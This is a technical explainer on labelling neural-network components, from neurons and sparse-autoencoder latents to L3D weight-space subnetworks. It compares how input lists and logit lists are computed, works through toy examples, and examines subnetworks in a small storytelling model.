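# Labelling a network component from the inputs that most drive it and the output logits it most affects

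## What does it mean to label a component by its top inputs and its most affected logits?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. They usually split the network into parts and then describe each part. A common way to do this uses two lists. The input list holds the dataset samples on which the part matters most. The logit list holds the possible outputs whose scores change most when someone changes the part slightly. A person or another language model reads both lists and writes a label for the part, a few words that seem to cover them, such as "Arabic script" or "completes 'Thank' with 'you'".

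Labelling a component this way requires no prior idea of what the network might contain. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) contrasts free-form labels with older methods that tested a network against a fixed set of linguistic properties or human-defined concepts, and so could miss anything it had learned outside that set.

### From text to logits

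A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most language models are transformers, in which attention layers move information between positions in the text and feed-forward layers transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector at the last position into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary.

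The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Adding 2 to the middle logit makes the first two tokens tie at just under 0.50 each. If 2 is added to all three logits instead, the probabilities stay the same, so a logit has meaning only relative to the others. Image classifiers produce their outputs the same way, with a class such as "streetcar" in place of a token.

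### What can count as a component

The neuron is the most obvious component to label. A feed-forward layer multiplies the incoming vector by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another weight matrix. Each output of the nonlinear function is the activation of one neuron. Feldhus and Kopf follow the convention that a neuron fires when its activation is positive.

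Neurons are often poor units to label because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, which no short label could cover. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts.

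A neuron can have more than one meaning even without superposition. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a single neuron can only be on or off, and the data contain four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three tokens, for an average training loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, and therefore the neuron with two meanings.

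One response is to look for better units inside the same layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each learned direction is a latent, which many papers call a "feature", and it has its own activation on every token, as a neuron does. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents in the run they studied most closely.

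Another response is to split the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than the activations. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) introduced a method of this kind, L3D, in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. Its components, called subnetworks, are directions in weight space rather than clusters of neurons. Each direction specifies how far to move each weight in some block of the network relative to the others, and two subnetworks can involve the same weights. A subnetwork has no activation that researchers can read off while the model runs, so they have to construct a number that measures how much it matters on a given text.

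### What a derivative with respect to a component measures

The logit list is based on derivatives, which measure how each logit responds to a small change in the component. Suppose raising a latent's activation by 0.01 raises the logit for "you" by 0.03. The derivative of that logit with respect to the latent is then about 3. A negative derivative means that the logit falls as the latent's activation increases. For a subnetwork, the quantity that changes is how far the weights move along the subnetwork's direction, and the derivative gives the rate at which each logit changes as the weights start to move.

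Standard software computes derivatives directly, so nobody has to make the change by hand. But a derivative is exact only for vanishingly small changes. Networks contain nonlinear functions, so a derivative of 3 at the starting point does not guarantee that a change of 1 will raise the logit by 3, or raise it at all. The first-order effect is the prediction we get by extending the derivative in a straight line.

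### The recipe

With these pieces in hand, the procedure has three steps.

1. Run a large number of samples through the network, compute for each one a relevance score for the component, and keep the few samples with the highest scores. For a language model, a sample is a stretch of text that ends at a particular token.
2. On each of those samples, compute which logits shift most when the component changes slightly, and keep the top few.
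3. Read both lists and write a short label.

The relevance score can be as simple as the component's activation, or it can measure the component's effect on the output.

Chrisman and colleagues applied the first two steps to one attention block of tiny-stories-8M, a small language model trained on simple stories. They split the block into 100 subnetworks and, for each subnetwork in use, printed the top five texts and the five most affected logits on each text. Their entry for subnetwork 59 reads as follows.

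| Text, up to the token where the model predicts | Most affected logits |
|---|---|
| to sleep." Tom gave back the jewelry and said, "Thank | you, background, ptions, mats, react |
| Lily nodded and said, "Thank | you, opes, ptions, mats, speakers |
| , "Thank | you, ptions, background, technique, bolts |
| It looked happy. "Thank | you, ptions, opes, bolts, zel |
| Ben smiled and said, "Thank | you, ptions, opes, background, bolts |

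Several of the texts begin mid-sentence because the samples are 16-token pieces of stories. All five end in "Thank", and "you" is the most affected logit every time. An obvious label would be "completes 'Thank' with 'you'", but Chrisman and colleagues leave it to the reader to label the subnetworks. They also describe the table of ten entries that includes this one as cherry-picked, so this example shows the method at its most persuasive.

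Even here the label goes beyond the lists. "Ptions", "mats" and "bolts" are not plausible continuations of "Thank" in a children's story, and a reader who writes "Thank → you" has left them out. Chrisman and colleagues also rank the logits by the absolute size of the derivative, so the ranking doesn't show whether a step along the subnetwork's direction makes "you" more or less likely. And anyone who saw only the left-hand column would have guessed "you" for the right-hand one, since so few other words follow "Thank" in English. The match between the lists would probably be stronger evidence if the next word in the texts had been harder to predict.

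### Two claims in one label

"Completes 'Thank' with 'you'" sounds like a single statement. It makes two claims, and either could be true without the other.

The label makes one claim about inputs, that the component matters when the text ends in "Thank". This could be wrong because the component also matters on many other texts that did not reach the top five, or because it does nothing on many texts that do end in "Thank". Bricken and colleagues distinguish these problems as a lack of specificity (when the component is active, the context is usually there) and a lack of sensitivity (when the context is there, the component is usually active).

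The label's other claim is that the component changes the output score of "you". A component could matter on every "Thank" but mainly affect the score of some other token. It could also have a large derivative for "you" but make no practical difference, because the rest of the network has already determined the prediction.

Bricken and colleagues write that a useful decomposition should let researchers interpret both the conditions under which a component is active and its downstream effects, in a way consistent with those conditions. Consistency is an extra requirement because computing the lists of top inputs and most affected logits does not guarantee that they will match.

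### Where the recipe came from

The practice of listing a component's top inputs predates today's language models. To learn what a single unit in an image classifier responded to, researchers collected the images that activated it most, or used optimisation to synthesise an image that would. Vision models have polysemantic neurons too. Bricken and colleagues cite one in the vision network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

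*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) made prominent use of output effects as well. The researchers fed one million images through InceptionV1, took the activations at one random position in each image, and laid them out on a flat map with similar activations close together. They divided the map into cells, averaged the activations in each cell, and generated a synthetic image of what the average represented. Then they labelled each cell with the class it most supported, according to a linear estimate of its effect on the class logits. Readers could see both what excited a pattern of neurons and which class that pattern favoured.

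The pictures and the class names did not always match. Some cells showed open water with no animal, but were estimated to most affect the logits for "starfish" and "sea lion". This makes sense if the network uses water as evidence for sea animals, but a label based only on the pictures would still have differed from one based only on the logits. In the early layers, the estimated effects were small and the class names were sometimes close to arbitrary.

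The idea that a language model component has an input side and an output side came from a reading of the feed-forward layer. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021) pointed out that this layer has almost the same mathematical form as a memory that stores key-value pairs. Each neuron has a key vector, which determines which inputs activate it, and a value vector, which it adds to the layer's output in proportion to its activation. Geva and colleagues conjectured that the key captures a pattern in the text and that the value represents the distribution of tokens that tend to follow the pattern. On that view, the input list describes the key and the logit list describes the value. In 2022, Geva and other co-authors used vocabulary projection to read value vectors as tokens, multiplying each vector by the unembedding matrix and looking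 at the tokens with the highest scores. The key-value account is still in use, for instance in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

Feldhus and Kopf recount that Bills and colleagues automated label writing in 2023 by having the language model GPT-4 label every neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 worked only from text that strongly activated each neuron. The same year, Bricken and colleagues published an interactive page for each latent that showed its activating examples beside its effects on the logits.

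In the best-known example from Bricken and colleagues, text in Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one latent is active. The logits that the latent raises most belong to Arabic characters and to the fragments that encode them. Bricken and colleagues stress that the autoencoder learned only from the layer's activations, not from the model's outputs. The logit effects could therefore have failed to match the inputs, so the match is a real check on the latent.

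L3D (2025) applied the same pair of lists, top inputs and most affected logits, to directions in weight space, where comparing the two lists is a weaker check. L3D learns its subnetworks from how the model's outputs respond to changes in the weights, and it scores samples by a subnetwork's effect on the output. A subnetwork's top inputs are therefore those where moving the weights along its direction would most change the prediction. Because both lists measure influence on the output, they agree to some extent by construction.

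Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, automated a variant of this labelling method for adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which splits each weight matrix of a language model into many simple pieces. They had a language model write eight-word labels for 10,000 of these pieces. The evidence they gave it differs from L3D's in two ways. They drew the example texts at random from all those on which the piece is active, whereas L3D shows only the top few. For outputs, they gave the labelling model statistics on the tokens that the decomposed model predicts while the piece is active, rather than the tokens whose logits change when someone perturbs the piece.

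## How are the two lists computed?

Researchers build the input list by scoring each sample and sorting the samples by score. They build the logit list the same way, with one score per possible output. There are several ways to calculate each score, and the choice can change a component's lists and therefore its label.

### Ranking samples by activation

The simplest relevance score for an input is the component's activation on it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) uses the name MaxAct for labelling a component from the inputs with the highest activations. A single run over the dataset gives the scores for every component.

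The list of inputs depends on the dataset. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded the activations of sparse autoencoder latents, about 131,000 per layer, on 10 million tokens of text. On average, 15% of the latents in a layer never fired, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On text closer to the model's training data, those shares fell to 1% and 15%.

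A latent with an empty input list may therefore still fire on other text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that a public database listed as never firing and tried to activate them, often with inputs built from the tokens on their logit lists. They activated 62% of the latents from the residual stream (the running vector at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to) and 9% of those from feed-forward layers.

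Activation is also limited as a relevance score because a component can respond strongly to an input while making almost no difference to the prediction.

### Ranking samples by effect on the output

Ablation measures that difference directly. Researchers run each sample twice, once normally and once with the component set to zero, and use the gap between the two predictions as the relevance score. A common measure of the gap is the KL divergence. If the model gives token *t* probability p_t normally and q_t after the ablation, the divergence is

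KL(p‖q) = Σ p_t · ln(p_t / q_t),

summed over all tokens. It is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a component adds 2 to one token's logit. If the model's three logits are 4, 4 and 0, ablating the component changes them to 4, 2 and 0, and the KL divergence is about 0.43. If the logits are 4, −2 and 0, ablation again lowers the second logit by 2, but the divergence is only about 0.003 because that token is very unlikely with or without the component. The component could have the same activation in both cases, so a ranking by activation would treat the two cases as equally relevant.

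Ablation takes a lot of compute because each component needs its own run on each sample. Researchers can also use it to choose which components to label, instead of choosing samples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranks latents by the damage caused by setting each one to zero, then labels the top 100 and a random 100 for comparison.

For image classifiers, *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) proposes Relevance Maximization, another method that takes the output into account. It ranks images by a neuron's estimated relevance to a particular prediction instead of by the neuron's activation. Researchers can choose the correct class, the predicted class or any other class as the target, so the same neuron can have a different input list for each class.

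Ranking by activation or ablation is hard to apply to an L3D subnetwork. A subnetwork has no activation, and it has no obvious zero setting because L3D does not split the trained weights into parts that sum to them. In one very small model, Chrisman and colleagues could switch off a computation by moving the weights far enough along a subnetwork's direction. They note that this is less straightforward in models that respond to weight changes in more complicated ways.

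### L3D's gradient score

Chrisman and colleagues use derivatives to score samples instead. For one sample and one subnetwork, the calculation works like this:

1. Run the model on the sample *x* to get its output, f(x). Pick another sample at random, and use the model's output on that one as a reference, *y*.
2. Measure the divergence *D* between f(x) and *y*. For the language model, *D* is a KL divergence.
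3. Compute the gradient of *D*, a list that holds the derivative of *D* with respect to each weight in the block.
4. Multiply each entry by a coefficient that L3D has learned for the subnetwork, add up the results, and drop the sign.
5. Repeat with other references and take the average.

If *r* stands for the subnetwork's list of coefficients and W₀ for the trained weights, steps 1 to 4 give

I(x, y) = | r · ∇D(f(x, W), y) |, evaluated at W = W₀,

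and step 5 gives

I(x) = (1/n) · Σ I(x, y_j), summed over the *n* references.

Chrisman and colleagues produced their input lists by scoring 10,000 samples that they had not used to train L3D, with 10 references for each sample.

For example, suppose a block has three weights and a subnetwork has r = (1, 0, 2). With one reference, the gradient is (0.4, −0.2, 0.1), so the weighted sum is 0.4 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.6. With another, the gradient is (−0.3, 0.1, 0.05), so the sum is −0.3 + 0 + 0.1 = −0.2. The signs differ because the same small step moves the output away from the first reference and towards the second. Taking absolute values before averaging gives a score of 0.4. Averaging the signed sums would give 0.2, because the two effects partly cancel.

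#### Why the score needs a reference

A first-order gradient cannot measure how far a small step moves the output from where it started. The divergence of an output from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, and the gradient of a smooth function is zero at its minimum. Every subnetwork would therefore score zero on every sample.

Chrisman and colleagues considered three possible references. One was a uniform output, with the same value for every token or class. It doesn't reflect the model's typical outputs, and they argue that it would bias L3D towards subnetworks that influence outputs with unusually high or low values.

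Another option was to average the model's outputs over the dataset or a batch. This reflects the data, but averaging can remove meaningful correlations between outputs. In a set of children's stories, the average might assign some probability to each of "you", "time", "park" and a full stop, a mixture that would not suit any single sentence.

Chrisman and colleagues chose the model's output on another random sample as the reference, so the reference is always an output the model really produces. This makes the gradient noisy, because it depends on which sample is used, and the noise could slow training. They considered this option the most principled and least biased of the three, but did not test the choice rigorously. All three options gave reasonable results in early experiments on toy models.

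#### Which output changes count towards the score

The divergence also determines how much each token's logit matters. Let *p* be the model's probabilities on the sample and *q* the probabilities in the reference. If *D* is KL(q‖p), its derivative with respect to the logit of token *t* is p_t − q_t. A small step in the weights therefore changes *D* at the rate

Σ (p_t − q_t) · (rate of change of logit *t*).

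If a token is very unlikely in both outputs, p_t − q_t is close to zero, so the token adds almost nothing to the score, however fast its logit changes. Using KL(p‖q) instead would change the multipliers, but they would still be tiny for such tokens.

This may help explain why the odd tokens "ptions" and "bolts" appeared beside "you" in the entry for subnetwork 59. Such unlikely tokens can have done little to put those texts at the top of the input list, but they could still appear in the logit list because it ranks tokens without regard to their probability.

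### Choosing which samples to show

After ranking the samples, researchers choose which ones to show the person or model writing the label. The highest-scoring samples, the obvious choice, can be a very small fraction of the samples that use the component. During training, L3D used subnetwork 59 on 2.3% of samples. At that rate, about 230 of the 10,000 texts would use it, and the top five would be about 2% of those. L3D used subnetwork 76 on 41% of samples, so its top five would be about 0.1% of the texts that use it. The top samples can also include near-duplicates. For subnetwork 10, three of the five texts were just "that day on".

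The alternatives are to pick at random from all the samples on which the component is active, or to divide those samples into ranges by activation and pick some from each. Paulo and colleagues compared these approaches, giving a language model 40 examples of 32 tokens each:

- Top examples often led to concise, specific labels that described those examples accurately but did not fit the rest.
- Random examples led to labels that covered more of the latent's range, sometimes at the expense of the strongest examples.
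- Examples from each tenth of the activation range sometimes led to labels too broad to be meaningful.

A natural compromise is to mix top examples with examples from across the activation range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives the labelling model up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations, so the top examples make up about a third of a full set. Bushnaq and colleagues used only random active examples for VPD, which has its own learned relevance score called causal importance.

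The random choice of activating examples can affect how well a latent's label scores. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had one language model write labels for latents and another score the labels against the latents' real activations. They then repeated this with new random draws of activating examples from the same dataset. The average scores stayed fairly stable, but individual latents' scores varied between draws. On three of the four scoring methods, the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

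### The derivative on each sample

For the logit list, Chrisman and colleagues look at what happens as the weights start to move along the subnetwork's direction, *v*. After a step of size δ, the weights are W₀ + δv and the model's output on *x* is f(x, W₀ + δv). For each logit, they compute

| d f(x, W₀ + δv) / dδ |, evaluated at δ = 0,

and keep the five logits with the largest values, separately for each top sample.

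The two lists use absolute values. The overall sign of a derivative has no fixed meaning, because L3D is equally likely to learn a direction or its exact opposite, and both describe the same subnetwork. If the derivative for "you" is 3 along *v*, it is −3 along −*v*. The relative signs are informative, because two logits with opposite signs move in opposite directions whichever way the weights move, but the printed lists omit these signs too.

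The input list uses the coefficients *r*, which extract the subnetwork's share of a gradient, while the logit list uses the direction *v*, which turns that share back into a change in the weights. L3D learns *r* and *v* separately and does not require them to point the same way. A sample can therefore score highly on *r* even if a step along *v* would affect another sample more.

### Vocabulary projection

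Neurons and latents allow a much quicker calculation called vocabulary projection, which Geva and co-authors used to read value vectors as tokens. It works because a neuron or latent often adds its vector directly to the residual stream, which the unembedding matrix, W_U, later turns into logits.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call their version of this method VocabProj. For a component with output vector v_f, they compute

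w = W_U · LayerNorm(v_f),

where LayerNorm is the rescaling step that the model normally applies just before the unembedding matrix. The result, *w*, has one score for each token in the vocabulary. They give the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to a language model, which writes the label. The calculation involves no text at all, so each component has a single logit list.

A latent in a sparse autoencoder has two vectors that researchers could project. The encoder vector determines which inputs activate the latent, and the decoder vector is what the latent contributes when it is active. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried both in a small test and chose the decoder vector because it generally led to better labels. This was surprising because the test measured how well the labels described the latents' inputs, and the encoder vector might have seemed better suited to that.

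### Amplification

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested a method that they call TokenChange. It uses a large change to the component and observes the result. They run the model on some random prompts and record its logits at every position. Then they run it again with the component's activation fixed at a chosen value, *m*. For each token *t*, the score is

average of [ logit of *t* with the activation fixed at *m* − normal logit of *t* ],

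taken over all prompts and positions. They used 32 prompts of 32 tokens each, 1,024 positions in total, and passed on the 20 tokens at each end of the ranking.

Because the prompts are random, the component would normally be inactive at most of those positions. A latent that usually fires on one token in a thousand would be active at about one of the 1,024 positions. TokenChange therefore mostly measures the effect the latent would have in contexts where it is normally inactive, whereas L3D computes its derivatives on the samples where the subnetwork matters most.

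The methods also differ in how much compute they need. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that labelling every feed-forward neuron in the small language model Gemma-2 2B takes about 3.9 × 10¹⁶ operations with MaxAct, 2.8 × 10¹⁴ with VocabProj and 9.9 × 10¹³ with TokenChange. The TokenChange figure looks too low. Their rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so one pass over 1,024 tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹³ operations in a model with two billion parameters. Their estimate would therefore cover only about eight passes, but TokenChange needs a separate amplified pass for every neuron. It takes little compute for a few components, but beyond a few thousand it would probably take more than MaxAct, which handles all of them in one run.

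### Averaging the derivative over many prompts

It is also possible to keep the small change and average its effect over many contexts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, does this for the residual stream of Claude models. Its researchers consider a small change to the residual stream at position *t* in some layer, and compute how the final residual stream responds at that position and at every later position *t′*. These responses form a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. For each layer, they average it:

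J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t,

where *h* is the residual stream. The average covers all positions *t*, all positions *t′* from *t* onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Multiplying J by the unembedding matrix then gives the average effect on the logits.

The Jacobian is averaged over prompts to isolate the model's general disposition to say a word. A Jacobian from one prompt mixes that disposition with the particular use the model is making of the concept in that prompt. Someone who wants to know what a component does in one sentence has reason to prefer the single-prompt version.

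The formulas for the different methods are closely related. Ignoring the rescaling step, for a component that adds the vector *v* to the residual stream, vocabulary projection gives W_U · v, the averaged derivative gives W_U · J · v, and a derivative on one sample gives W_U · J(x) · v. Here J(x) is the Jacobian for that sample, and J is the average Jacobian. Vocabulary projection is therefore the special case in which J is the identity matrix, meaning that the later layers pass *v* along unchanged. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* makes the same point about the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to the residual stream in an earlier layer.

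That assumption is more reasonable in later layers. In roughly the first third of the model, the logit lens and the averaged Jacobian assigned almost perpendicular directions to a given token. The cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular, rose to about 0.7 by the middle layers and approached 1 at the end. But the averaged Jacobian isn't reliable in the early layers either, since its token lists there were mostly uninterpretable.

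| Method | Change to the component | Follows the effect through later layers? | Where researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L3D's derivative | Vanishingly small | Yes, to first order | On each top sample separately |
| Averaged derivative | Vanishingly small | Yes, to first order | On average over many prompts |
| VocabProj | None | No | Without any text |
| TokenChange | Large | Yes, in full | On average over random prompts |

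### A worked example

The roles of the two lists are easier to see in a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a model with no nonlinear step takes an input *x* of two numbers, multiplies it by a weight matrix W to get a hidden vector, and multiplies that by another matrix U to get the logits for "you", "me" and "dog".

Now take a subnetwork whose direction in weight space is the matrix u·aᵀ, where *a* and *u* are vectors. When the weights move by δ in this direction, the logits become

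U(W₀ + δ·u·aᵀ)x = U·W₀·x + δ·(a·x)·Uu.

The first term is the original output and the second is the shift, so the shift per unit of δ is (a·x)·Uu. a·x is a number that depends on the input, and Uu is a fixed list with one entry per logit.

Let a = (1, 0.5) and Uu = (0.8, −0.6, 0.1). For the input (2, 0), a·x is 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, and the shifts are twice the entries of Uu.

| Input | a·x | Shift for "you" | Shift for "me" | Shift for "dog" |
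|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 0.2 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| (−1, 1) | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.05 |

Ranked by the size of the shift, the inputs are in the order (2, 0), (0, 2), (−1, 1), and *a* alone determines this order. Changing *a* to (0.5, 1) would put (0, 2) first without affecting the order of the tokens. The most affected logits in every row are "you", "me" and "dog", in that order, and Uu alone determines it. Changing Uu to (0.1, −0.6, 0.8) would put "dog" first for every input without affecting the order of the inputs.

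The input (−1, 1) reverses the signs. A step that makes "you" more likely for the other two inputs makes it less likely here, and makes "me" more likely. L3D's logit list would be the same for all three inputs because it uses absolute values. The label "promotes 'you'" would name a token the subnetwork affects, but would get the direction of the effect wrong for this input.

If a·x is the activation of a component that contributes (a·x)·u, and TokenChange fixes that activation at 3, the logits shift by (3 − a·x)·Uu. The multiplier is 1 for (2, 0), 2 for (0, 2) and 3.5 for (−1, 1). The sign no longer reverses, and the shift is largest on the input where the component's normal activation was lowest.

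The separation between *a* and Uu also disappears if we rank the inputs with L3D's gradient score, because Uu then influences both lists. For simplicity, let the coefficients *r* match the direction u·aᵀ. The score for one reference is then the size of a·x multiplied by the size of Σ (p_t − q_t)(Uu)_t. Suppose the reference gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. If the model's own probabilities for (2, 0) are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the score is about 0.03. If its probabilities for (0, 2) are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the score is about 0.6. The input (0, 2) then ranks above (2, 0), even though its logits shift half as much.

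### Why the logit list changes from sample to sample

In the linear model, every input had the same logit list, but with a nonlinear step the list can depend on the input. Suppose the hidden vector has two entries, and the model applies a ReLU before multiplying by U. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero, so a small change to an entry affects the logits only if that entry is positive.

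Uu is the sum of the parts that pass through each entry, for example (0.9, −0.1, 0) through the first and (−0.1, −0.5, 0.1) through the second, which add up to (0.8, −0.6, 0.1) as before. If both entries are positive for some input, its logit list is the same as in the linear model. If only the first is positive, the shift per unit of δ is (a·x) times (0.9, −0.1, 0), and "you" comes first. If only the second is positive, the shift per unit of δ is (a·x) times (−0.1, −0.5, 0.1), and "me" comes first. Vocabulary projection would put "you" first in all of these cases, because it skips the ReLU. An average over equal numbers of inputs with only the first entry positive and inputs with only the second positive would also put "you" first.

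A transformer has many such steps after the component. Feed-forward neurons can be on for one text and off for another, and a small change can alter which earlier positions an attention layer reads from. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Jacobians of individual samples sometimes varied so widely that a few extreme ones could distort the average, and the researchers tested medians and outlier filters as alternatives.

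The variation in L3D's lists can come from rank as well as nonlinearity. The direction u·aᵀ in the worked example has rank 1, so it responds to one input pattern and contributes one vector. The subnetworks that Chrisman and colleagues found in the language model can have rank up to 25 in each attention matrix. A direction of rank 2 shifts the logits by (a₁·x)·Uu₁ + (a₂·x)·Uu₂, so the most affected logits can change with the input even in a completely linear model.

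In the same model, subnetwork 21's lists of affected logits vary widely from text to text. For a text ending "They went to the", the most affected logits are "hospital", "doctor", "nurse", "car" and "pool". For one ending "talked on the", the list begins with "phone", "telephone" and "cellphone", and for "Tim threw the", it begins with "ball", "balls" and "basketball". All five of the subnetwork's top texts end in "the", but no token appears in more than one of the five logit lists. A reader could still label the subnetwork "predicts a noun that fits after 'the'", but only by generalising across the lists, because the tokens have nothing else in common.

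## What do the labels look like when a network's weights have been decomposed?

Subnetwork 21 is one of 100 directions L3D found in a single attention block. Its label is useful only if the direction corresponds to something the model does. Nobody knows the right decomposition of a language model, so Chrisman and colleagues first tried L3D on small networks they had trained to do known calculations.

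### How L3D finds its subnetworks

L3D learns its subnetworks from the same kind of gradient that it uses to score samples, with the output on another random sample as the reference. It looks for a set of subnetworks that can rebuild these gradients, using only a few subnetworks for each one. Training repeats four steps:

1. Compute the gradients for a batch of samples.
2. Use each subnetwork's coefficients, *r*, to turn each gradient into one number per subnetwork.
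3. Keep the largest 10% of these numbers across the whole batch, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.
4. Multiply each remaining number by its subnetwork's direction, *v*, and add up the results for each sample. Then adjust *r* and *v* to bring these sums closer to the original gradients.

The reconstruction error is the length of the part of the gradient that L3D fails to rebuild, divided by the length of the whole gradient. Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient on some sample is (3, 4), which has length 5. If L3D keeps one subnetwork and it supplies (0, 4), the missing part is (3, 0), which has length 3, so the error is 3/5, or 60%.

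Step 3 favours subnetworks that matter a lot on some samples and hardly at all on others. Without that property, a reader would learn very little from a short list of top inputs. L3D also restricts each subnetwork to a low rank, which saves memory. Chrisman and colleagues also expect a circuit that handles only a few features to be simpler than the whole model.

### Networks with a known right answer

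The simplest test was a standard toy model of superposition. The model is trained to compress five input features into two hidden numbers and then restore them, which can work only because few features are active at once. The correct decomposition has one subnetwork per feature, made up of the weights that encode and decode that feature. L3D found all five subnetworks, and their encoding directions were nearly parallel to the model's. The reconstruction error was 19%, which Chrisman and colleagues relate to samples in which several active features interfere with each other.

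Each weight in that model serves only one feature, which is unlikely in a real network. The next model has ten inputs, five hidden units and ten outputs. Each output is a different weighted sum of the inputs, with coefficients drawn at random between 0 and 3, so a weight between a hidden unit and an output helps carry the contributions of several inputs. L3D again found one subnetwork per input, with an error of 6.4%. Chrisman and colleagues then estimated the coefficients by multiplying the weights along each subnetwork's main path. The estimates correlated strongly with the true values (r² = 0.92, where 1 is perfect). Of the toy models, this one comes closest to testing a logit list, because an input's coefficients determine how much it moves each output.

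Another model has 30 inputs in six groups of five, and the inputs in a group always have the same sign. Chrisman and colleagues ran L3D with eight subnetworks, of which six each corresponded to one group and two went unused. A subnetwork can therefore cover several features if those features always occur together in the data, and a label that named only one of the five would be too narrow.

The hardest model squares each of five inputs, using four hidden layers of nonlinear units. L3D found one subnetwork for each input, but the error was 32%. Chrisman and colleagues attribute much of this error to the 10% rule in step 3, which allows an average of only half a subnetwork per sample when there are five. When they gave L3D only three subnetworks, it found subnetworks for three of the inputs and none for the other two, rather than merging the five calculations into three. The labels for such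 a decomposition could all be correct and still leave out two fifths of what the model does.

Chrisman and colleagues also pushed the weights along one subnetwork's direction at a time and ran 1,000 inputs through the altered model. In the superposition model, this mainly changed the output for the subnetwork's own feature on samples where that feature was active, and slightly changed the outputs for features with overlapping encodings. In the squaring model, larger pushes began to affect outputs on unrelated samples, but outputs on the relevant samples still changed far more. When they pushed along two subnetworks at once, the relevant outputs changed mostly independently.

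In these small models, a subnetwork's effects were largely confined to the inputs and outputs that a good label would name. Chrisman and colleagues report no equivalent test for the language model, so its labels are based only on the two lists.

### One hundred subnetworks in a storytelling model

The main text of the L3D paper says that the attention block came from layer 7 of tiny-stories-8M, but the appendix lists weights from layer 4. Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed an image classifier, for which the text gives block 4 and the appendix block 7, so they may have swapped the numbers. The layer affects how to read the lists. They wanted a middle layer because subnetworks near the output might simply match the next token, while those near the input might match the current one.

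L3D's reconstruction error was 40%, which Chrisman and colleagues think may be because they used only 100 subnetworks. L3D used every subnetwork on at least some texts, and about ten on the average text. Chrisman and colleagues judged most of the subnetworks interpretable, and mention some that detect word pairs and phrases, parts of grammar, and subjects from earlier in the sentence. The ten in their main table are their favourites, so the full set in the appendix is a better guide to what labels would look like.

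Many of the 100 subnetworks are about stock phrases. A typical story in the training data begins "Once upon a time, there was a little girl named Lily", and the appendix has at least one subnetwork for almost every step of that opening. For each subnetwork, the table below shows the end of one of its top texts and the first three words or fragments on its logit list.

| End of the text | Subnetwork | Most affected logits |
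|---|---|---|
| Once upon | 5 | a, an, SEC |
| Once upon | 33 | the, time, first |
| Once upon a | 80 | week, few, day |
| Once upon a time | 86 | there, at, in |
| a time, | 73 | in, a, the |
| Once upon a time, there | 43 | was, manship, yles |
| Once upon a time, there was | 45 | an, the, one |
| was a little | 66 | girl, boy, rolled |
| there was a little girl | 95 | named, Camer, irs |
| there was a little girl | 50 | who, full stop, called |
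| there was a little girl named | 84 | Lily, L, Sara |
| a little girl named Lily. | 24 | She, He, Max |

Some of these subnetworks are easy to label. "Predicts 'Lily' after 'girl named'" seems a fair summary of subnetwork 84, and "completes 'Once upon' with 'a'" fits subnetwork 5 if we ignore fragments such as "SEC" and "irled".

For five of the twelve subnetworks (33, 80, 73, 45 and 50), the word that normally continues the opening is not among the five entries on the logit list. The clearest case is subnetwork 80, whose top texts all end in "Once upon a" but whose lists contain "week", "few", "day" and "while", and never "time". Someone who saw only the texts would probably have labelled it "completes 'Once upon a' with 'time'". It may instead adjust how strongly the alternatives compete with "time". The lists omit signs, so they don't show whether it strengthens or weakens those alternatives.

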